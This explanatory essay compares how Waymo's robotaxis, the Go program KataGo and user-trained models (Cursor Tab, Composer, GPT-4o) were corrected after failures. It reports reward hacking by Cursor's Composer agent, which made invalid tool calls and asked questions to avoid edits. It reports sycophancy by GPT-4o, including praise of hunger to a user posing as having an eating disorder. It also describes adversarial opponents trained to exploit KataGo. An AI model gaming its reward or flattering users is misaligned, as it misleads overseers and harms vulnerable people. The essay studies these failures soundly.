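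On 18 November, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Several robotaxis could not get through and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service there, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in an online registry of incidents. However, one of the cars still on the road blocked a flooded crossing, and another broke down elsewhere in the city.

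The blocked crossing could be a sign of progress, because a car that stops at the edge of deep water blocks traffic but does what the San Antonio car should have done. The disabled car is harder to explain that way. Outsiders can't tell whether the response to flooded roads had improved since April without knowing whether either car had entered the water.

### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo expanded its freeway driving in 2025, and problems with closed lanes began in spring 2026. The dates below come from the amended recall filing of 2 July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

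| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone |
| 19 April | Five more such entries in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has measures against planned closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes with active construction |
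| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving until engineers have found and dealt with the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | The software update begins |
| 25 June | Cars start to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All cars capable of driverless operation have the update |

In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the closure signs, which is a failure of detection. Waymo's first measures improved what it calls awareness of freeway closures and the response to them. If the operator knows about a planned ramp closure, it can route the cars elsewhere, and it matters less whether they can read the sign. This requires that someone has announced the closure and that the operator has the right ramp and hours.

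Waymo says that some of the Bay Area cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, and/or that some may have recognised it but given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second failure could happen where lanes merge. If a truck is moving over from one side and the only empty space is behind a row of cones, a system that gives too much weight to avoiding the truck will drive through the cones, even if it recognises cones perfectly.

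Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo during one of the May incidents. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the lanes were merging, there were construction signs and lights, and the car sped up with police pursuing it. Slade told CBS San Francisco that he thought they were going to die.

The June software addressed both causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them higher priority, much as the previous autumn's hotfix had done for school buses. It also made a car slow down when it detects that it may already be in a construction zone, which limits the harm if the earlier steps fail. Waymo also gave its remote workers more ways to help a car leave a construction zone.

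This took 79 days from the first Phoenix event, or 42 days from the Bay Area ones. That is not much better than the 56 days for the school-bus hotfix, but the restrictions kept the cars away from the hazard for part of that time. The return to freeways was gradual. On 30 July, Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, still expected it in the Bay Area "in the coming days".

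Twelve of the thirteen entries happened on two days. The filing does not give the number of separate closures, but if several cars drove into the same one, each car after the first repeated a mistake that another copy of the software had made there shortly before. A fleet could in principle do much better than a group of human drivers, because an operator that noticed the first entry could mark the lane as closed on the map that all the cars use, and the rest would stay out within minutes.

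### Eleven more entries after the fix

The June fix either failed or did not cover enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the recall documents, reports that Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, reported that Waymo's cars entered construction zones three times in Burlingame, south of San Francisco. It also described a Waymo trying to get around a Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways.

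Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and on 19 November filed a new recall (26E086) covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. According to The Straits Times, the company said none of the closed-lane events had caused a collision or an injury, and that it was still working on a remedy. In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving a day after the Bay Area entries. In the autumn, more than five weeks passed between the first entry and the DMV's ban, apparently without a general stop. A restriction can take effect within hours, but only after somebody decides the events are serious enough.

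The cars involved almost certainly had the June software or a later release built on it. According to the July filing, every car capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June, and new cars receive the latest release. But Waymo has not published the software version of each car in the eleven events. The June recall also listed only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November recall includes the sixth.

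It is harder to establish why the fix was not enough. Waymo says that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed lane and continue in it. This could equally describe a car that does not recognise a strange arrangement of cones or one that recognises the closure but prioritises something else. A later release could also have weakened the June fix, just as the August 2025 release worsened the cars' behaviour at school buses.

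We cannot tell from the counts whether the June software helped. Waymo's filing lists thirteen entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and there were eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the two periods look about equally bad. But the fleet had grown in the meantime, restrictions had kept some cars off the freeway for part of the spring, and the July filing mentions "other events" that it does not count. The software would have cut the rate per construction zone by more than two-thirds if the cars passed three times as many zones in the autumn, but it may have achieved nothing if they passed fewer than in the spring.

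The freeway stop is a much tighter restriction than the one for floods. Every map shows where the freeways are, so nobody has to predict anything, and a car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But the stop also rules out all other freeway driving, most of which was presumably sound. Passengers have to take slower routes or ride with a human driver, which has its own risks. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is even roughly right for freeways, a long stop could cause more harm than the closed lanes did.

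Some hazards cannot be avoided with a restriction of this sort. On the same day, Waymo filed another recall after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. An officer can turn up at any intersection without notice, so Waymo could have kept its cars away from this hazard only by taking them off the streets. It changed the software instead, and finished that update on 6 November, thirteen days before it filed the recall.

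## KataGo and the positions its training had missed

Unlike a robotaxi, a Go program can practise any situation it could face, as often as its developers like, without hurting anyone. So if more training can close gaps in coverage for any system, it should do so for a Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all.

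KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, plays Go better than any human. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a head start of two stones. Two stones are worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* says Shin chose that head start because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

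### What self-play leaves out

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a board position and estimates how promising each move is and how likely the player is to win. Before choosing a move, the program searches ahead through the moves and replies that the network rates highly. Each step of this search is called a visit, and more visits usually mean stronger play. Training then adjusts the network so that its move ratings are closer to the search's results and its win estimates are closer to the games' actual outcomes. The improved network plays the next games.

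Self-play corrects most mistakes, because if the network overrates a risky move, the copy on the other side can exploit it. But both sides run the same network, so if it wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe, the side that could capture the group is unlikely to try. The group then survives, and the result seems to confirm that it was safe.

In an invented example, a large ring-shaped group appears in one self-play game in 100,000, and the other side seriously attacks it in one in fifty of those games. After ten million games, the training data contain 100 rings. In 98 of those games the other side never seriously attacks the ring, so only two games could show that it was in danger. Another ten million games would add more misleading examples than useful ones.

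KataGo's developers knew that self-play games could be too uniform. A release note for version 1.8.2, reproduced in the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, describes a fix for a fault "believed to be limiting the diversity" of the games. The developers had also filled a gap in its training by hand before. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes extra training on a single very hard Go problem, added at the end of a regular run.

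### A ring of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such gaps by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. The new program started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, and whenever it was winning often enough, the researchers switched it to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

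The opponent first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule that KataGo may pass only when passing cannot change the outcome. The opponent then lost all 1,000 test games. The researchers then trained a new opponent against the protected program, and it found a very different weakness.

The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the group if it responded in time, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

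With no search, KataGo lost every game. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97% of 1,000 games. It still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits and 72% of 50 with ten million, where one move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The opponent plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the opponent's games and learned the plan well enough to use it without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones. In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek puts Pelrine's record at 14 wins in 15 games.

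A human professional who lost this way would surely start counting the liberties of her ring-shaped groups. The bot couldn't learn from a loss because its weights were frozen, so Pelrine could use the same plan the next day. Retraining KataGo would not have stopped him until the bot was running the new network, and one forum member supposed that the bots on that server still ran old ones.

In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu recalls testing several other Go programs when the weakness first came to light, "in like 2020 or 2021", and finding the same misjudgement in all of them. The repair began in December 2022, at least a year later. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them, which may be why fixing it did not seem urgent.

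According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu thinks the network learned a way of counting liberties that works on groups with branches but fails on loops. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means that each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about liberties travels along a group step by step. On a branching group it stops at the ends, but on a ring it could come round again and be counted twice. Wu's evidence is that the network's estimate goes badly wrong when he adds the connection that closes a loop, but not after other small edits. He also says the theory is unproven.

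### The repair and the next opponents

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring plan was already under way. They later added positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

This worked against the original opponent. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, and all 50 games with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further against repaired networks, for the equivalent of 1,155 days on one V100 data-centre chip. The retrained opponent won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

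Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* with later networks that had received more than twice as much of this special training.

| KataGo network | Opponent's plan | KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A new ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | The same ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" plan, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
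| May 2024 | A larger, oblong ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | The same oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |

KataGo can evaluate 26,000 variations within a 20-second time limit, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. If a variation is roughly equivalent to a visit, this number falls between the two larger settings in the table.

The gift plan exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture, so a dead group of the opponent's comes back to life. This happens although the network's input includes a list of the moves the rule forbids. In February 2024 the developers added training positions from both plans that had beaten the December network. The May network trained on these positions but lost to the oblong ring.

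The win rates in May show that 17 months of such training had not removed the weakness. Because the researchers trained a different opponent for each network, the higher rates do not show that the repair backfired. The researchers estimate that each opponent in the table took at most 13% of the computing used to train the network it beat.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an opponent against KataGo and training KataGo against that opponent. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest opponent and the rest were self-play, to preserve its ordinary skill. The final network usually beat all the earlier opponents if it had at least 16 visits. But the last opponent, trained against that network, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

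A separate opponent that had taken no part in the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits. It gets the program to make bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a gap between them that are normally strong shapes, and these grow into a ring (see *Iterated adversarial training*). Its win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence had some effect. But training against trick opponents had apparently weakened the program's ordinary play. In games at 4,096 visits each, the unprotected network from which the researchers had started beat the protected one 66% of the time.

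The third defence used a vision transformer, a different kind of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. At 65,536 visits, the new program still lost 78% of its games to a ring opponent trained against it. Wu's theory therefore can't fully explain the weakness, since the convolutional design is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. However, their transformer program had much less training than KataGo and none on the special positions, so its failure is weak evidence about how a transformer with both would perform.

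When the professional Ryan Li played a successor to KataGo that had been trained from scratch, he opened with the "flying dagger", a complicated corner sequence that had troubled earlier programs. KataGo's developers had fixed this weakness by adding hand-made positions to its training data. The successor was trained without those positions, and the weakness appears to have returned, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

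### Examples and the danger they share

To a human player, the rings are all the same trap. They differ in size, location and the stones inside them, but Tseng and colleagues say none is noticeably harder to defend against. Someone who has fallen for one can explain to a beginner in a sentence or two what to watch for, and the beginner can apply that to rings neither of them has seen. An amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment could save the game almost every time.

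Training on examples taught KataGo to handle the rings in its training data and others close to them, but it could still lose to a somewhat different ring. Wang and colleagues compared the activity inside the network before and after this training on a ring position. The differences were strongest in a few places, and removing a stone to break the ring changed the activity in those same places in a similar way. The training had apparently changed how the network processes rings in general, rather than just making it memorise boards, but the change was not reliable enough.

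Wu gives one reason why a network is slow to learn to recognize the danger in earlier positions. When he wrote in the forum thread, most of the improvement was in positions a few moves before the capture. A network first has to learn that a nearly surrounded ring is lost. A search from an earlier position can then show that the ring is in danger, and training can teach the network to recognize the danger a little sooner. An opponent can still make the capture inevitable many moves ahead, before the network recognizes the danger.

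The passing trick was much easier to fix because the researchers could express the danger as a rule. Software can check exactly whether a pass can still change the outcome. A rule for rings would require judging whether a ring can still escape capture, which is what KataGo gets wrong.

KataGo has changed a good deal since these experiments. Its developers released transformer networks in the summer of 2026, and the project reported on 15 September 2026 that training with them was fast and healthy. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* credits the new networks with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, although AI Sensei sells analysis that uses them. There is some reason to hope that they also handle rings better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* combines convolutional and transformer layers in a network designed to handle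 such long-range patterns, and Tseng and colleagues describe an early version of that network as more robust but still vulnerable. Nobody appears to have published a test of KataGo's 2026 networks against opponents trained to beat them. Without such a test, the networks' greater strength and their wins against old opponents cannot establish whether the weakness is gone.

### Average failures and deliberate ones

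Suppose a program loses 90% of the games in which it faces a certain trap, and the trap has five equally common variants. Engineers add examples of four of them to the training data. The program now never loses to those four, but still loses 90% of the time to the fifth. Its average failure rate is

(4 × 0% + 1 × 90%) / 5 = 18%

which looks like a great success, since it was 90% before. If opponents stumble into the variants at random, the program will lose about 18 of its next 100 games against the trap.

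An opponent looking for a weakness tries the variants one after another. At worst, she loses four games before she reaches the fifth variant. If she then sticks with it, she wins about 0.9 × 96 ≈ 86 of the 100 games. The average applies only if the variants keep turning up in fixed proportions. Because she chooses which variant to play, the program's failure rate against her soon approaches its rate on its worst variant.

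Making the fifth variant rarer does not help against her. If it came up by chance in only one trap in a million, the average failure rate would fall below one in a million, but she would still win about 86 games. The test against KataGo's original opponent was misleading for the same reason. A network that wins 50 games out of 50 against that opponent can look repaired and still lose once the opponent is trained again.

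Real opponents have to find the fifth variant among far more than five possibilities, and a repair can make that search take more computing. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker needed more computing for each percentage point of win rate against the repaired network than against the old one. They think exploiting KataGo might take too much computing to be practical after much more training of this kind. But every copy of a network has the same weakness, so the search has to succeed only once. A human expert could reproduce several of the later plans by hand.

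With most hazards, such as floodwater on a robotaxi's route, nobody is searching for the system's weaknesses. If the variants of a hazard arrive by chance, the average is a reasonable guide, as long as it accounts for how bad each failure is. A fix that covers four of five equally common and equally harmful variants then prevents four-fifths of the harm, and it shouldn't be withheld because it misses the fifth. KataGo's history supports this up to a point. People used it from 2019 to 2022, and nobody is known to have beaten it with a ring in that time, so the weakness hardly mattered to most users.

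But the mix of situations a system meets can change even if nobody means any harm. Suppose a car fails at 90% of construction zones with an unusual arrangement of cones, and only 1% of zones have it, so the average failure rate is 0.9%. If a large contractor then adopts that arrangement and the share rises to 30%, the failure rate becomes 27% with no change in the software. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again months after a fix, without anyone trying to make them fail.

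People have blind spots too, as RobertJasiek points out in the forum thread. Shin had one in his first game against KataGo, which he lost. The program's second move was an approach that human players seldom use. Shin thought it was slightly inferior, but he said it "made all of my preparation over the past month useless".

Two days later KataGo took the same corner point as before. According to International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, Shin changed his reply, and the players followed a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board. This left KataGo less room for surprises, and Shin won that game and the next. Three games are too few to prove that the new reply caused the wins, and Shin wasn't confident that he could win consistently with two stones. Still, he had changed his play after one defeat, which the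 KataGo bot on the public server could not do after losing to Pelrine.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo, because nobody has trained an opponent for thousands of processor-days against a version of Shin whose play never changed. Such an opponent might well find a plan that beat him every time. But the real Shin would notice after a few losses and start to play differently, and a plan that worked on him would not necessarily work on another professional.

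Tseng and colleagues propose several remedies, including a defence that keeps updating the program while opponents search for weaknesses. KataGo's developers have been doing this slowly and by hand since 2022, adding positions to its training data as players and researchers find them. A downloaded network keeps its weaknesses until the user replaces it with a newer one.

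## GPT-4o and Cursor Tab, retrained on their users' reactions

KataGo's developers collected corrections by hand, but a company with millions of users constantly receives rough corrections, because people keep what is useful and ignore or complain about the rest. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used these reactions to train its software to interrupt programmers less often. OpenAI used them in a spring 2025 update that led ChatGPT to flatter people. In both cases, experience from real use changed the model's weights, but only through training that the company ran.

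### From an accepted suggestion to a change of weights

Cursor Tab is a model that predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The editor may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. This and all other figures on Cursor's models come from the company, and no outsider appears to have checked them.

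The "RL" in that title stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program gives each action a number, the reward, and adjusts the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

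0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero only if p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore make a suggestion when it has more than a one-in-four chance of success and otherwise stay silent. The real reward also takes account of how long the suggestion is and whether it leads on to edits elsewhere in the code.

Say that in 100 similar situations the model shows a certain kind of suggestion 50 times, and users accept 5 of the 50 (invented figures). Those 50 suggestions earn 5 × 0.75 − 45 × 0.25 = −7.5 in total, while the 50 silences earn 0. Training should make the suggestion rarer, and the rule for doing this is called the policy gradient:

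∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the user's code, and a for the action, either a particular suggestion or none. π is the probability that the model takes this action, R is the reward, J is the average reward, and E is an average over many cases. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. An accepted suggestion moves the weights in that direction. A rejected one moves them a third as far in the opposite direction, because its reward is −0.25 rather than 0.75.

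A single rejection barely changes the model's weights, so a programmer who rejects a suggestion may see nearly the same one a minute later. The model improves through a very large number of small changes, most of them based on other users' reactions.

The formula holds only for actions that the current weights produced. After an update, the old data describe a model that is no longer in use, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions before it can take the next step. The loop runs as follows:

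1. Cursor releases the current version to users.
2. The editor records which suggestions they accept.
3. A program turns these records into rewards, and training adjusts the weights.
4. Cursor releases the adjusted version, and the cycle starts again.

Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours. For comparison, Waymo needed 56 days to get its school-bus hotfix onto every car.

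The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions (also an invented figure), they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

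GitHub Copilot, a rival product, got part of this effect without changing its main model. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot used a small separate model to score each situation from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jain guesses that the score estimated how likely the user was to accept a suggestion. This kind of filter resembles an operating restriction because it holds back bad suggestions while the main model still produces them.

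Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, present Cursor Tab as evidence that deployed systems should never stop learning. They argue that there is little justification for ignoring a reward signal that a system still receives in use. Cursor's figures support a narrower claim, because they compare the new model with the old one, not with a copy of the new model that stopped learning at release. Such a copy might have done just as well for months. The argument for continued learning depends on the world changing, which is plausible for code because programmers are always adopting new libraries and habits.

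At this volume, an error can recur many times even within a two-hour cycle. A bad suggestion that appears in one request in 100,000 would appear 4,000 times a day. That is about 330 times in two hours, compared with 240,000 times in 60 days for a company that releases a new model at that interval. One cycle will rarely be enough to remove the error, because each update changes the model only slightly.

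The larger limitation is that acceptance measures whether the programmer liked the suggestion at that moment. If she accepts code with a security vulnerability, the suggestion receives a reward of 0.75 and becomes more likely. She may discover the vulnerability months later, or never, and nothing in this scheme would take back the reward.

### Rewards that the coding agent exploited

In March 2026 Cursor reported that it was training Composer, its coding agent, in a similar way. Composer does larger tasks than Tab, reading files, running commands and changing code at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from use of the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights.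 It then runs tests to catch regressions before releasing the new version.

Cursor tried the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a press of the Tab key, because the user has had some time to reconsider it. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, which is too soon for many faults to appear.

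Twice, training raised the model's reward without improving its work, which researchers call reward hacking. One case involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests an agent writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call, so these calls received no penalty. Genuine attempts at hard tasks often failed and received a negative reward, so training made them less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 100%, invalid calls became more likely. Cursor corrected this by counting an invalid call as a failure.

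The other exploit, asking the user questions instead of making edits, looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so asking a question carried no risk. Suppose an edit has a 40% chance of earning +1 and a 60% chance of earning −1. Its expected reward is −0.2, so Composer does better by asking a question, which earns 0. Sometimes a question is the right choice, but nothing in the reward would ever make Composer stop asking and start editing. A robotaxi trained only on penalties for bad driving could similarly learn to stay parked. The share of Composer's responses with edits fell until Cursor's engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

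Jackson and colleagues think that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation. In a simulation, an agent that exploits the reward just gets a higher score, but real users notice when it isn't doing what they need, so each exploit works like a bug report. This argument is convincing for broken tool calls. As they acknowledge, it depends on a reward that captures what users want, and it offers no protection when users want something that is bad for them.

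Engineers had to make these two corrections. The automatic cycle could adjust the weights every five hours, but it was adjusting them in the wrong direction until the engineers noticed and changed what counted as success. Cursor doesn't report how long that took.

### The update that flattered its users

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it down within a day, after users got it to post racist abuse. Some of the posts only repeated what users had told Tay to repeat, so it is unclear how much the bot had learned.

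Unlike Tay's users, who were trying to corrupt the chatbot, ChatGPT's users in April 2025 were mostly just pressing a thumbs-up button under replies they liked. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this contributed to an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one case that Bloomberg reported, and that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts, ChatGPT supplied affirmations in praise of hunger to a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

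OpenAI trains such a model first on a large body of text and then on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI does not describe how it turned the ratings into rewards. A common method is to train a second network to predict how users would rate a response and use its prediction as the reward.

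The relative weight of the signals can decide which behaviour wins. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher if only the main signal counts, but the flattering reply scores higher if both signals count equally.

| Share of ratings in the total reward | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
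|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Training with the first mix favours honesty and training with the second favours flattery, although each signal's score for each reply is unchanged. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were therefore probably one cause among several. Waymo's school-bus fault also came from a change that worked well enough until it interacted with another part of the system.

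Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better responses. By that description, flattery is a form of reward hacking, but users don't report it as a bug because they enjoy it.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. The results of its standard tests, which use fixed sets of questions, were generally good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Only the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had doubts. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery.

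OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test could not have settled the testers' doubts, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into training. If ratings are biased towards agreeable responses, training on them will produce a more agreeable model, and that model will score better on a test that uses them. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that did not depend on whether users were pleased.

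OpenAI withdrew the release within about five days. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

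Developers can correct a system much faster if they have a sound earlier version to restore. Waymo's engineers had to write and test new behaviour around school buses, while OpenAI could restore the old weights. But a rollback only removes what the update added. The restored GPT-4o had learned nothing from the episode, and OpenAI still had to find a different way to train later models.

Users' complaints helped expose the problem that their reactions had helped cause. A person may well press thumbs-up on a flattering answer to her own question, yet be alarmed when she reads what the chatbot told somebody else. Users who complain in words can also explain what is wrong with a response, which they can't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

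### The slower correction

OpenAI took far longer to change how its models respond to people who want agreement or are in distress. The results below are OpenAI's own measurements.

| Date | Measure | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | New system prompt for GPT-4o | No figure |
| 28–29 April 2025 | Return to the earlier GPT-4o | No figure |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, with training against sycophancy | Sycophancy 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users than with GPT-4o |
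| September 2025 | Trial of switching sensitive messages to other models | No figure |
| 3 October 2025 | Update of GPT-5 with clinicians' help | 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations than with the August version |
| 2026 | Summaries of earlier safety-relevant context for the model | With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses up 39% in suicide and self-harm cases |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document that reports its safety tests, describes the main GPT-5 model as the successor to GPT-4o. To train the new model, OpenAI scored responses to typical conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052. The 69% and 75% reductions are preliminary results from early A/B tests with real users. They are better evidence than the fixed test, which may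 resemble the training too closely. Still, if the scoring detects open flattery more reliably than subtle flattery, training may leave the subtle kind in place, and the same scoring would miss it in the tests.

The August version of GPT-5 flattered users less, but it still did poorly in tests of how it handled people in distress. OpenAI's addendum to the system card gives it a score of 0.273 on difficult mental-health conversations and 0.507 on conversations with users who relied on it emotionally. The October version scored 0.926 and 0.976. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. They do show that the August training left much of the problem unaddressed.

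The October correction relied on professionals' judgement of what would help users instead of on users' approval. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors helped by writing ideal responses, rating the models' responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in such conversations, then used them to train and evaluate the model.

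In a separate comparison, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the type of conversation. This is a much smaller improvement than in the automated scores above, partly because those scores compare the new model with a different predecessor. The clinicians' ratings are also somewhat noisy, since they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

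The October version came 162 days after the flattering update began to reach users. Not all of that time went to correcting one fault, because OpenAI was also widening the problem it wanted to solve. Even so, the gap was far longer than Cursor's two hours.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. It had first removed the model in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Surge AI, a company that sells evaluations of AI models, recounts that many users protested that the new model was stiff and robotic. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In September it began testing a system that sends individual sensitive messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers), according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reposted in Willison (2025). This was an operating restriction,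 like the one on Waymo's cars during floods.

The protest shows how hard it is to decide when to replace a model based on users' approval. It doesn't prove that users were attached to the flattery, because people can prefer a warmer chatbot without wanting to be flattered.

The more recent measure does not change the model's weights. OpenAI describes adding short safety summaries to the model's input, so that the model can interpret a seemingly harmless remark in the context of earlier ones. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses rose by 52% in cases where users might harm others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes.

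### Errors that users report and errors they reward

Cursor Tab is close to an ideal case for learning from users' reactions. Its mistakes are small and frequent, and the user who judges a suggestion sees the mistake at once and is the one inconvenienced by it. A harmful chatbot response can be serious and rare, go unnoticed at first, and hurt someone other than the user who judges it.

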